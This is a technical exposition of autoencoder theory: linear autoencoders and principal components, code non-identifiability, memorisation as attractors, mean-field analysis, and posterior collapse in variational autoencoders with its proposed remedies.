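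With $d=10$ and $k=3$ there are 120 ways to choose three principal directions, and all but one of them give saddle points. In a related paper, Baldi warned that saddle points with a low loss are harder to escape because fewer directions lead down from them. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for the number of independent directions of descent. There are 21 from the subspace of directions 8, 9 and 10, but only one from that of directions 1, 2 and 4. Kawaguchi proved in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that deeper linear networks also have no bad local minima, although with more than three layers some saddle points have no direction of negative curvature.

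Baldi and Hornik point out that the autoencoder's error on an unseen point is exactly that point's distance from the principal subspace.

### The code is determined only up to mixing

The loss depends on the two matrices only through their product. For any invertible $k\times k$ matrix $G$, the encoder $GW_1$ and decoder $W_2G^{-1}$ give the same reconstructions as $W_1$ and $W_2$, because $W_2G^{-1}GW_1=W_2W_1$. Suppose the data have three uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9, 4 and 1, and the code has two dimensions. The table below shows what four codes do with the data point $(3,2,1)$. All four attain the minimum loss of 1.

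| Code | Code of $(3,2,1)$ | Reconstruction | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1,\ x_2)$ | $(3,\ 2)$ | $(3,2,0)$ | 4 |
| $(x_1+x_2,\ x_1-x_2)$ | $(5,\ 1)$ | $(3,2,0)$ | 5 |
| $(x_1+x_2,\ 0.01\,x_2)$ | $(5,\ 0.02)$ | $(3,2,0)$ | about 20,003 |
| $\left(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\ \tfrac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)$ | $(3.54,\ 0.71)$ | $(3,2,0)$ | 4 |

Only the code $(x_1,x_2)$ has the principal components as its coordinates. Whether this matters depends on how the code is used. A linear probe with plenty of labels can undo any invertible mixing, so all four codes work equally well for it. A method that compares codes by distance would almost ignore $x_2$ if it used $(x_1+x_2,\ 0.01\,x_2)$, and a person interpreting single coordinates would usually be looking at arbitrary mixtures.

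Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to reach a rather random-looking $G$. They thought this was why earlier experimenters had found the work spread evenly over the hidden units and had missed the connection with principal components.

### What weight decay fixes

Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, removes part of the ambiguity. Kunin and colleagues analyse the loss

$$L(W_1,W_2)+\lambda\left(\lVert W_1\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2\right),$$

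where $\lambda>0$ is the strength of the penalty and $\lVert W\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$. If $G$ stretches the code by a factor $s$ in some direction, the decoder has to shrink it by the same factor. The cost of doing so grows with $s^2+1/s^2$, which is smallest at $s=1$. The only mixings that remain free are those that stretch nothing, namely rotations and reflections. In the table, the code rotated by 45 degrees has the same sum of squared weights as the principal components, while the two stretched codes have larger sums. Kunin and colleagues also prove that the encoder becomes the transpose of the decoder.

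The penalty makes the reconstruction less accurate. The network multiplies the component along $u_i$ by $1-\lambda/\sigma_i^2$, and drops it if $\sigma_i^2$ is below $\lambda$. For the variances 9 and 4, $\lambda=1$ gives factors of 0.89 and 0.75. With $\lambda=5$, the code loses the second direction, no matter how many data points we collect.

Because each direction shrinks by a different amount, we can recover the principal directions after training by computing the singular vectors of the decoder matrix, which standard software does quickly. The study began with a surprising claim from 2018 that this works for a linear autoencoder without any penalty. Kunin and colleagues found that the accompanying software used weight decay, and the claim's author retracted it after they wrote to him. In their test on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the singular vectors matched the principal directions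 when the penalty applied to the encoder and decoder separately. They did not match when there was no penalty or when it applied to the product $W_2W_1$.

To make the coordinates of the code themselves line up with the principal directions, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, give each coordinate its own penalty, $\lambda_1<\dots<\lambda_k$. The cheapest coordinate then takes the direction with the most variance, the next cheapest takes the second, and so on. They prove that, if $\lambda_k<\sigma_k^2$, the minimum determines every coordinate up to its sign, and again there are no other local minima. (A linear variational autoencoder can also recover the axes.)

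The word "eventually" in their title refers to the speed. Gradient descent finds the right subspace quickly and then turns the code very slowly towards the right axes, along a narrow and almost level valley of the loss. The number of steps depends on the ratio between the steepest and the gentlest curvature at the minimum, for which Bao and colleagues prove the lower bound

$$2(k-1)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_k^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}\right)\sum_{1<i<k}\left(\sigma_i^2-\sigma_k^2\right),$$

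even for the best choice of penalties. If the variances are $k,k-1,\dots,1$, the bound is about 580 for a code of 10 dimensions and about 113,000 for one of 50. The slow stage barely registers in the training or validation loss, so someone who watched only the loss would stop with the right subspace and the wrong axes. Bao and colleagues speed up the rotation by adding a term to each update that is not the gradient of any loss.

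So even in the simplest model, we can infer little about the code's coordinates from a low reconstruction error. Using the principal axes as coordinates is only a convention based on variance, and those axes may not separate the classes in a later task.

### Linear denoising

Adding noise to the input does not resolve the ambiguity. If every training step adds fresh noise of variance $s^2$ to each coordinate, the denoising loss averaged over the noise is $L(W_1,W_2)+s^2\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$, a result Kunin and colleagues cite from earlier work. The extra term depends only on the product of the matrices, so any invertible mixing of the code still leaves the loss unchanged if the decoder undoes it. Denoising does change the reconstruction. It multiplies the component along $u_i$ by $\sigma_i^2/(\sigma_i^2+s^2)$, which shrinks weak directions more than strong ones.

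Ham and Fleissner (2025), in *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections*, derive the error on new data in a harder setting. There are fewer training points than dimensions ($N<d$), and each comes with a single noisy copy. The noise has total variance $\eta^2$, spread evenly over the $d$ coordinates. Esser and colleagues restate the theorems. Let $X$ hold the clean training data and $A$ the noise. As the penalty on $W_2W_1$ goes to zero, the best solution approaches

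$$W_2W_1=X_k\,(X+A)^{+},$$

where $X_k$ is the closest matrix to $X$ of rank $k$ and the plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse. This network sends every noisy training point exactly to the projection of its clean version onto the top $k$ principal directions. It has therefore fitted the particular noise in its training set.

Suppose also that training and test data lie in the same subspace of $r$ dimensions, with $r$ much smaller than $N$ and $d$ and with $N+r\le d$. For test noise of the same strength, the expected error is then, up to terms of order $1/d^2$,

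$$\sum_{i\le k}\frac{\ell_i^2}{(1+\alpha_i^2)^2}+\sum_{i=k+1}^{r}\ell_i^2+\frac{\eta^2}{d-N}\sum_{i\le k}\frac{\alpha_i^2}{1+\alpha_i^2},\qquad \alpha_i^2=\frac{N\sigma_i^2}{\eta^2}.$$

Here $\ell_i^2$ is the mean squared component of the test data along $u_i$. The first two sums are the bias, which falls as the bottleneck widens. The last sum is the variance caused by fitting noise. This variance grows with the bottleneck width and becomes very large when $N$ is close to $d$.

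More training data can make an autoencoder with a given bottleneck width perform worse. For example, suppose the data are small colour photographs with dimension $d=3{,}072$, and that along one direction they vary twice as much as the noise does in one coordinate. With 1,536 training images, widening the bottleneck to include this direction lowers the bias by 1.5 times the noise variance per coordinate and raises the variance term by 1.0 times, so the network does better with it. With 2,793 images, including it lowers the bias by 1.75 times the noise variance per coordinate but raises the variance term by 7.1 times, so the network does better without it. In experiments on CIFAR-10 images reduced to 100 dimensions, the best width also depended on the ratio of $d$ to the number of training images $N$.

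Many practical denoisers have a skip connection, which adds the input directly to the output so that the bottleneck only has to supply a correction. Ham and Fleissner prove that this connection greatly reduces the rise in error near $N=d$. But a correction of rank $k$ does not remove the noise in the other directions. Their formula therefore contains a term $\eta^2(1-k/d)$, which for $k=100$ and $d=3{,}072$ is about 97% of the noise.

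### Why the proof stops at nonlinear networks

All these results rely on the encoder and decoder combining into a single matrix. The reconstructions then lie in a flat subspace, and eigenvectors identify the best subspace. The outputs of a nonlinear decoder lie on a curved surface, and no comparable formula identifies the best surface. In 1989 Baldi and Hornik wrote that a rigorous extension to networks with sigmoid units, a common kind of nonlinearity, seemed more difficult.

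The ambiguity of the code also becomes much larger. If $h$ is any invertible function, linear or not, the encoder $h(f(x))$ and the decoder $g(h^{-1}(z))$ give the same reconstructions as $f$ and $g$, provided that the networks can express them. A flexible enough autoencoder can even reconstruct a whole training set perfectly from a code of one number. Its decoder can trace a curve that passes through 10,000 photographs in any order, so neighbouring codes may belong to unrelated pictures. The training loss is the same for every order, so only the inductive bias of the architecture and the optimiser can favour an order that gives similar pictures neighbouring codes.

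Das, Esser and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Linear and Overcomplete Regimes* that most existing theory covers either compression or nonlinearity, but not both. The results on linear autoencoders include compression, while those on wide autoencoders, whose codes have far more dimensions than the data, include nonlinearity. A wide autoencoder can place its input in a larger space without organising it, and the theorems mainly concern the map from input to output. Some use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation for extremely wide networks in which each weight hardly changes during training. Bao and colleagues note that in this regime a network can fit its outputs without finding meaningful codes. Das and colleagues also cite a solvable 2026 model by Vicente Conde Mendes and colleagues, in which nonlinear autoencoders learn structure that principal component analysis misses, but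 the test loss is a poor guide to how well they generalise.

### Networks that memorise their training data

When an autoencoder has more than enough weights to fit its training data, many functions reach zero loss, and gradient descent ends at one of them. A single linear layer whose weights start at zero learns to project every input onto the span of the training examples. If it is trained on one photograph, it can output only brighter, darker or inverted versions of that photograph. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for one nonlinear layer. Convolutional networks need more depth to memorise in this way, because each output pixel of a shallow one depends on only some of the input pixels.

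Deep networks show a stronger effect. *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2019) studies it by repeatedly feeding the output of the autoencoder $F$ back in as input. A training example $x$ that the network reproduces perfectly does not change, since $F(x)=x$. It is an attractor if all sufficiently close inputs also converge to it. This happens when every eigenvalue of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $F$ at $x$, is below 1 in absolute value.

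A network with 10 layers of 1,024 units was trained on 500 ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels until the error was below $10^{-8}$. All 500 pictures became attractors. Repeatedly applying the trained network to 40,000 unseen pictures and 20,000 images of random noise revealed no other attractors. The layers were narrower than the 4,096 pixels of a picture, so a bottleneck doesn't prevent memorisation when the training set is small.

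Networks with more capacity stored more training examples as attractors. When trained on 100 handwritten digits with layers of 512 units, a network of depth 1 stored none, one of depth 11 stored 24, and one of depth 31 stored 99. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also prove that infinitely many settings of the weights reproduce an example without making it an attractor, so the preference for attractors must come from training and not from a perfect fit alone.

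The proofs cover much less than the experiments. For one training example of length 1 and one hidden layer with a special starting point, the largest eigenvalue after training is

$$\frac{v\,\varphi'(v)}{\varphi(v)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the nonlinearity and $v$ is the final value of the encoder weights along the example. In a worked case with two sigmoid units, $v\approx0.929$ and the eigenvalue is about 0.263. Each pass then removes roughly three quarters of a small deviation, and five passes leave about 0.1% of it. For many examples at once, the 2018 paper has a theorem for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, but it holds the encoder weights fixed and assumes that different examples produce orthogonal hidden activity.

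These results also show why held-out reconstruction error is a weak test for autoencoders. A network can be arbitrarily close to the identity function, which copies every input without error, and still have its training examples as attractors. One pass through such a network may reproduce an unseen digit well, while repeated passes turn it into a training digit. Radhakrishnan and colleagues instead suggest measuring whether a network restores corrupted training examples. The identity function would fail that test, but a network that has only memorised its training set would pass it.

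### Recovering a planted model

Another line of work assumes that a simple model produced the data and asks whether training finds its parameters. Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2019), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, take

$$x=Az^*+\text{noise},$$

where the columns of the unknown matrix $A$ have length 1 and are nearly orthogonal, and the true code $z^*$ is mostly zeros. The autoencoder uses one matrix for both directions, with code $z=\varphi(W^{\top}x+b)$ and reconstruction $Wz$.

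The proof is easiest to follow when the data form clusters. Each column $A_i$ is then the centre of a cluster, and $z^*$ has a single 1 that marks the cluster of $x$. If every column $W_i$ is already close to $A_i$, a point from cluster $i$ has an inner product near 1 with $W_i$ and near 0 with the other columns. A threshold between these values switches off every unit except the $i$-th, so the code identifies the cluster. When the right units are active, each gradient step moves every $W_i$ towards $A_i$ and at least halves the squared distance between them, until only a small error remains.

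The conclusion is stronger than in the linear case. Because the true code is sparse and the encoder has a threshold, $W$ matches $A$ up to the order of the columns and, in one version of the model, their signs. This requires strong assumptions, including that training starts close to the truth and uses infinitely many samples. The theorem also applies to an approximate gradient instead of the exact one.

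Nguyen and colleagues drew 10,000 points from ten clusters in 784 dimensions and started training near the true centres, from the principal components, or at random. With little noise, the reconstruction loss fell to a low level in all three cases, but training recovered $A$ only when it started near the true centres. The other two starts led to the wrong parameters, even though the assumed model had generated the data.

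### A nonlinear bottleneck in the mean-field limit

The June 2026 analysis by Das and colleagues keeps both the compression and the nonlinearity. Their network has one hidden layer of $n$ neurons in the encoder, a code $\alpha$ that is a single number, and another hidden layer of $n$ neurons in the decoder:

$$\alpha(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x),\qquad \hat x=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}u_j\,\varphi(v_j\,\alpha(x)).$$

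An encoder neuron consists of a weight vector $w_i$ and a number $a_i$, and a decoder neuron consists of a number $v_j$ and a vector $u_j$. Both sums are averages, so they depend only on how the neurons are distributed. Mean-field theory takes $n$ to infinity and tracks the two distributions, much as physicists describe a gas by its density instead of tracking each molecule.

Training aims to lower the reconstruction risk $\mathcal R=\tfrac12\mathbb E\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$. In the limit, every neuron moves downhill on a potential, which measures how the risk would change if we added a little more weight at that neuron's position:

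$$\Psi_{\text{dec}}(u,v)=\mathbb E\left[(\hat x-x)\cdot u\,\varphi(v\,\alpha(x))\right],$$

$$\Psi_{\text{enc}}(w,a)=\mathbb E\left[\left((\hat x-x)\cdot\frac{\partial\hat x}{\partial\alpha}\right)a\,\varphi(w\cdot x)\right].$$

The decoder potential is low where a neuron's output would cancel the current error $\hat x-x$. This potential depends on the code $\alpha(x)$, and therefore on all the encoder neurons. The encoder potential depends on how the reconstruction responds to a change in the code, and therefore on all the decoder neurons. Training becomes a pair of coupled differential equations for the two populations. Earlier mean-field proofs treat a single population, and the risk is quadratic in that population's distribution. Here the encoder acts through the nonlinear decoder, so the risk is not quadratic, and Das and colleagues had to control the errors of both populations together.

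They prove that the risk $\mathcal R_n$ of a network with $n$ neurons per layer stays close to that of the infinite network during training. With high probability, and for small enough steps,

$$\sup_{t\le T}\left|\mathcal R_n(t)-\mathcal R(t)\right|\le O\left(\frac{e^{CT^2}}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $T$ is the training time, roughly the step size multiplied by the number of steps. For any fixed $T$ the difference vanishes as the network widens, but the required width grows extremely fast with $T$. The constant $C$ is at least $1{,}000\,B^{10}$ times a factor that depends on the learning rate and the dimension, where $B$ bounds the size of the data, the neurons' outputs and their derivatives. If $B$ and the largest learning rate are both 1, then $C$ is at least 1,000. At $T=0.1$, which is 100 steps of size 0.001, the exponential is already about 22,000, and it takes nearly 500 million neurons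 per layer for $\sqrt n$ to offset it. The theorem therefore justifies the infinite-width equations in principle, but it gives no useful error estimate for a network of ordinary size.

A separate bound compares the lowest risks that the finite and infinite networks can attain:

$$\left|\inf\mathcal R_n-\inf\mathcal R\right|\le\frac{3B^4+B^2}{2n}+\frac{B^4}{n^2}.$$

With $B=1$ and 1,000 neurons, the difference is at most about 0.002. The proof draws $n$ neurons at random from a nearly optimal infinite network. The resulting error in the code averages to zero, so only its square, which is of order $1/n$, affects the risk. This bound has no exponential factor, but it shows only that a good finite network exists. Gradient descent may not find it.

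The theorems require bounded data, bounded weights and a nonlinearity with two continuous derivatives, which excludes the popular rectified linear unit. Das and colleagues outline an extension to codes with any fixed number of dimensions and leave deeper encoders and decoders to future work.

Das and colleagues ask in their introduction what structure the learned representation has, but their theorems do not establish this. The error bounds apply to the reconstruction risk. They also show that the neurons of a wide network follow the coupled equations, so a solution of these equations would in principle determine the code. However, they do not solve the equations or prove that training reaches the lowest risk. They show that at a global minimum every neuron is at a lowest point of its potential, but this condition does not identify the code. The risk alone could not identify it either, because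 doubling every $a_i$ and halving every $v_j$ doubles the code of every data point and leaves all the reconstructions unchanged.

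## Codes that the decoder ignores

The reconstruction risk leaves the code of an ordinary autoencoder largely undetermined. A variational autoencoder has a further problem, because its objective can be at its best when the code carries no information at all. Posterior collapse means that the posterior over codes equals the prior for every data point:

$$p_\theta(z|x) = p(z)\quad\text{for all } x .$$

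By Bayes' rule, the exact posterior $p_\theta(z|x)$ equals the prior $p(z)$ if and only if the decoder's distribution $p_\theta(x|z)$ is the same for every code $z$. The encoder's approximation $q_\phi(z|x)$ can also collapse to the prior, sometimes even when the exact posterior does not.

In practice the collapse is usually approximate and affects only some dimensions of the code. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) counts a dimension as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior is below a threshold $\varepsilon$ for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the data. A test that needs less computation checks whether the variance of the encoder's mean for that dimension across the data exceeds a cut-off, usually 0.01. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (2026) points out that this test does not measure the shape of the variation.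 A coordinate that is almost zero for most inputs and large for a few can have the same variance as one that distinguishes all the inputs.

A collapsed model can still fit the data well, because a powerful enough decoder can model the data without using the code. The usual example is an autoregressive decoder, which generates an image pixel by pixel or a sentence word by word, conditioning each pixel or word on the earlier ones.

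### Rate and distortion

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, separate the evidence lower bound into two costs, the distortion $D$ and the rate $R$:

$$D=\mathbb E\left[-\log p_\theta(x|z)\right],\qquad R=\mathbb E\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)\right],\qquad \text{bound}=-(D+R).$$

The distortion is the bound's reconstruction term with its sign reversed, and the rate is its KL penalty. For discrete data with entropy $H$, these costs bracket the information $I$ that the code carries about the input:

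$$H-D\ \le\ I\ \le\ R .$$

The left inequality holds because no decoder can predict $x$ better than the information in $z$ permits. The right inequality holds because the rate equals $I$ plus the KL divergence from the prior to the encoder's output averaged over all the data. A rate near zero therefore shows that the code carries almost no information about $x$, but a high rate doesn't show that the code is informative.

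The best possible value of the bound is $-H$, and a model attains it whenever $D+R=H$. If $H$ is 80 nats, a model with unlimited networks can attain this value with a distortion of 80 and a rate of 0, or equally with a distortion of 40 and a rate of 40.

Alemi and colleagues built a small dataset from one hidden binary variable plus noise, so that the true code carried 0.5 nats. Training on the variational bound matched the data distribution almost perfectly but gave a rate of 0.0002 nats, which means the code carried almost no information about the input. They then trained the same networks to minimise the distortion at a target rate of 0.5 nats. These networks fit the data equally well, and their code recovered the two hidden groups. Dozens of random starts gave essentially the same results. However, the choice of target relied on knowing the true process.

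They also trained one architecture with an autoregressive decoder on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, multiplying the rate in the objective by a weight $\beta$, where $\beta=1$ gives the ordinary bound. All loss values in the table are in nats.

| $\beta$ | Rate | Distortion | Bound | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 | unrelated to the input |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 | same digit, different details |
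| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | −128 | same digit and style |
| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 | nearly exact |

The code is empty at $\beta=1.10$ and preserves the digit's class at $\beta=1$, yet the two bounds differ by only 0.3 nats. Across 209 training runs with 12 architectures, the best bound was −80.2, at a rate of zero, so choosing a model by its bound would have selected a useless code.

*λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) reports a similar case with two autoregressive models. They scored 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, but the decoder's output was 6.2 times as sensitive to the code in one model as in the other.

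### The linear threshold

Collapse can occur even without a powerful decoder. Lucas and colleagues analyse a variational autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are linear. For centred data, the decoder outputs a Gaussian with mean $Wz$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Averaging over the Gaussian code gives $x$ a Gaussian distribution with covariance $WW^\top+\sigma^2 I$, where $I$ now denotes the identity matrix, so we can study the exact likelihood instead of the bound.

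Suppose one column of $W$ has length $w$ and points along a principal direction in which the data have variance $v$. The model's variance in that direction is $w^2+\sigma^2$, and its contribution to the average log likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac12\left[\ln(w^2+\sigma^2)+\frac{v}{w^2+\sigma^2}\right].$$

This is largest when $w^2+\sigma^2$ is as close as possible to $v$. If $v$ exceeds $\sigma^2$, the best choice is $w^2=v-\sigma^2$. Otherwise the noise alone has at least as much variance as the data, so any positive $w$ makes the fit worse and the best choice is $w=0$. The table shows the result for data variances of 4, 1.5 and 0.5, with $\sigma^2=1$ and a three-dimensional code.

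| Data variance $v$ | $w^2$ | Model's variance | Posterior variance of the code | Rate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two of the three latent dimensions remain active. The third has collapsed at the global maximum of the exact likelihood, since its posterior variance equals its prior variance.

Lucas and colleagues also prove that replacing the likelihood with the bound adds no new local maxima in this linear model. When the columns of $W$ are orthogonal, the encoder can match the exact posterior, and the bound then equals the likelihood. Otherwise, rotating the code slightly leaves the likelihood unchanged but lets the encoder match the posterior better, so the bound can still rise.

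Losing the third dimension is reasonable if variation of that size is noise, but many public implementations simply fix $\sigma^2$ at 1. Learning $\sigma^2$ helps in the linear model. Suppose the code has two dimensions and $\sigma^2$ starts at 2, so that only the direction with variance 4 is worth encoding. The best $\sigma^2$ is then the average of the variances left out of the code, $(1.5+0.5)/2=1$. Once $\sigma^2$ falls below 1.5 on its way to 1, the second dimension becomes worth using. The largest variance left out always exceeds the average unless all the left-out variances are equal, so these collapsed solutions become saddle points when $\sigma^2$ is learned.

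Deep networks follow this theory only in part. Lucas and colleagues trained networks with a 200-dimensional code on handwritten digits, and counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior was below 0.01 nats for 99% of the inputs. With $\sigma^2$ fixed at 10, 1 and 0.1, about 90%, 27% and 3% of the dimensions collapsed, as the linear case would suggest. When they learned $\sigma^2$ instead, it ended between 1.18 and 1.32 from every starting value, but the share of collapsed dimensions still ranged from 23% to 74%. Fewer collapsed dimensions don't imply a better fit, since the setting with the best bound had 48% collapsed and the setting with the least collapse had a bound about 20 nats worse.

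### Beyond linear decoders

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extend the threshold to nonlinear networks, but only for the collapse of the whole code. They start from the fully collapsed solution, in which the decoder always outputs the data mean, and ask whether a small change can improve the bound. A short calculation shows why the architecture hardly matters. Let $t$ be the coordinate of a data point along a direction with variance $v$. Give the encoder a faint signal with mean $at$, and let the decoder add $bz$ along the same direction. For small $a$ and $b$, the distortion falls by $(2abv-b^2)/2\sigma^2$ and the rate rises by $a^2v/2$. With the best choice, $b=av$, the bound changes by

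$$\frac{a^2v}{2}\left(\frac{v}{\sigma^2}-1\right).$$

The change is positive only if $v>\sigma^2$, so the collapsed solution is stable when $\sigma^2$ exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction, which is 4 in the example above. With a weight $\beta$ on the rate, the condition for stability becomes $\beta\sigma^2>v$.

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 images reduced to 8 by 8 grey pixels, where the largest variance was 23.78. They also tested it with convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where the largest variance was 22.15. In both cases the rate fell to about zero near the predicted point. The proof assumes Gaussian data and a Gaussian decoder with fixed noise, so it does not cover the autoregressive decoders that collapse most readily. It also shows only local stability, so a better solution may exist further away.

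More data doesn't always prevent collapse. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023) analyse a minimal model in the limit of many dimensions and find that above a certain value of $\beta$, collapse is inevitable for any dataset size. Below that value, reaching the best rate-distortion trade-off at high rates takes a relatively large dataset.

### Three explanations

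The traditional explanation is that the KL term in the bound pushes the encoder towards the prior. Demisse describes the mechanism for one code dimension with encoder standard deviation $s$. The gradient of the bound with respect to $s$ is

$$g+\frac1s-s,$$

where $g$ comes from the reconstruction term. The KL part always pushes $s$ towards 1, its value under the prior. If $g$ vanishes faster than $1-s$ as $s$ approaches 1, nothing stops the dimension from collapsing once it is close. This explains how collapse can be stable, but the result of Lucas and colleagues shows that the KL term is not always to blame, since exact likelihood can have the same collapsed optimum. The bound can still cause harm when the encoder's distributions are too simple to match the exact posterior. An informative model then pays for the mismatch, and a collapsed one does not.

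He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, attribute collapse to the encoder lagging behind the decoder during training. They trained a model with a one-number code on artificial sequences and tracked the means of the exact and approximate posteriors for 500 data points. Both sets of means started near zero. The exact posterior means then spread out, which shows that the decoder had begun to use the code, but the encoder's means stayed near zero. The bound penalises the gap between the two posteriors, and training closed that gap by making the decoder stop using the code.

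To test the explanation, He and colleagues updated the encoder many times before each decoder update, until the code's information about the input stopped rising. On a collection of Yahoo texts, ordinary training gave a rate of 0.0 and a negative log likelihood of 329.0 nats per text. With the same model and objective, the new schedule gave a rate of 5.6 and a negative log likelihood of 328.2. Collapse here was a failure of optimisation, because ordinary training had missed a better solution. But the gain in likelihood was small, and an autoregressive model with no code scored 328.0. The new schedule also took two to four times as long as ordinary training across the three datasets.

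Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that the exact posterior collapses if and only if the code is non-identifiable, meaning that the likelihood of the dataset is the same for every value of the code. Their main example is a model with a binary code for cluster membership, fitted to data from two well-separated clusters. The model can assign one cluster to each code value, but a flexible decoder can achieve an equally high likelihood by producing the full mixture for both values. Wang and colleagues also sampled from the posterior of a linear model by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which avoids the encoder's approximation. As they increased the decoder noise, the posterior still approached the prior, and it collapsed at $\sigma=1.5$. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary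 information*, study a stronger requirement than an identifiable code, namely that the data determine the whole model.

The theorem follows from Bayes' rule in a few lines. It describes what a collapsed solution is but doesn't predict when training will reach one. Wang and colleagues conclude that collapse arises mainly from the model and the data. This conflicts with the results of He and colleagues, who avoided collapse on the same data without changing the model. The accounts are otherwise mostly compatible. A large noise variance or a very flexible decoder can make a collapsed solution optimal, and a slow encoder can lead training to one even when it is not optimal.

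*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) claims more broadly that collapse reflects the general inability of data to determine hidden factors exactly. This seems to blur a useful distinction between uncertain and uninformative dimensions. In the linear example, the strongest dimension keeps a quarter of its prior variance after we see the data, so it is informative even though its exact value remains uncertain.

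### What the remedies guarantee

Annealing starts training with a small weight on the rate and raises it to 1. The final objective is the ordinary bound, so annealing guarantees nothing about the final code. With annealing, He and colleagues still found a rate of 0.0 on the Yahoo texts, and Lucas and colleagues found that the posterior typically collapsed again once the weight reached 1. Keeping the weight $\beta$ below 1 throughout training is more effective but changes the objective. With $\beta=0.2$, the rate on the Yahoo texts rose to 19.1, but the negative log likelihood worsened to 332.2.

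With a weaker decoder, a model that reaches a good enough bound must use its code. If the best decoder in the chosen class that ignores the code has distortion $D_0$, any model whose bound is better than $-D_0$ must have a positive rate. But training may not reach such a bound, and the linear example shows that even a weak decoder can leave some dimensions unused. A weaker decoder may also fit worse. He et al. cite a convolutional decoder that had a rate of 10.0 on the Yahoo texts but a negative log likelihood of up to 332.1.

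In the vector-quantised autoencoder that van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in 2017, the encoder picks one entry from a learned list of $K$ vectors. With a uniform prior over the list, the KL term is always $\ln K$, or about 6.2 nats for 512 entries, so training cannot lower it by discarding information. The code may still carry no information about the input, because the KL term is the same even if the encoder picks the same entry every time.

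Methods that enforce a minimum rate also fail to guarantee that the code carries information about the input. The free-bits method ignores the KL gradient of a dimension once its divergence falls below a threshold, which removes the incentive to reduce it further. The δ-VAE restricts the prior and the encoder so that they can never match. For example, if the prior has variance 1 and the encoder must use variance 0.5, each dimension has a rate of at least 0.097 nats. An encoder that outputs the same Gaussian with variance 0.5 for every input meets this requirement but transmits no information, so a minimum rate alone cannot guarantee the minimum use of information that Demisse credits to free bits.

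Wang and colleagues instead require the decoder to be injective, so that different codes always produce different distributions. This rules out exact collapse of the true posterior. In their experiments on Fashion-MNIST, the share of active dimensions rose from 10% to 100% and the log likelihood improved from −258.8 to −242.3. However, the computation needed for training can grow with the square of the number of weights, and a dimension can still be almost useless. For example, a linear decoder with $w=0.001$ and $\sigma^2=1$ is injective, but the rate is only about $5\times10^{-7}$ nats. *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network* (2023) reports such near-collapse in practice and reduces it by requiring the output to change by at least a chosen multiple of any change in the code. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse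 in VAEs* (2025) lets the required sensitivity vary across the code space.

Demisse's own remedy adds less noise to the code than the encoder specifies, but computes the KL penalty from the specified amount. On binary digit images, it reduced the number of collapsed dimensions from 16 of 30 to 1. However, the objective is no longer a lower bound on the likelihood. At the setting with the best score, a dimension with a specified standard deviation of 0.65 incurs a penalty of 0.14 nats for its width, but the penalty would be 1.81 nats if it were computed from the noise actually added. Over 30 such dimensions the difference is 50 nats, more than the reported improvement of 19. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, the corresponding setting also made samples from the prior clearly worse.

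The target rate of Alemi and colleagues has the clearest guarantee in the ideal case, where the networks have unlimited capacity. The lowest distortion at rate $R$ is then $H-R$. A model that reaches it closes the gap between the lower and upper limits on $I$, so the code must carry exactly $R$ nats. The weight $\beta$ offers no such control in this case, because the total cost is $H-(1-\beta)R$, which is lowest at the maximum rate when $\beta<1$ and at zero rate when $\beta>1$. Real networks may miss this optimum. The target also sets only the amount of information, so a code of six nats could record either a digit's class and slant or the values of eight unpredictable pixels.

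## Whether unlabelled data determine the underlying factors

Many users want a code to record the factors behind the data, such as an object's position and colour, ideally each in its own coordinate. To see whether this is possible, suppose that the factors $z=(z_1,\dots,z_d)$ follow a distribution $p(z)$ and that we observe only the data $x=g(z)$, where $g$ is an unknown function.

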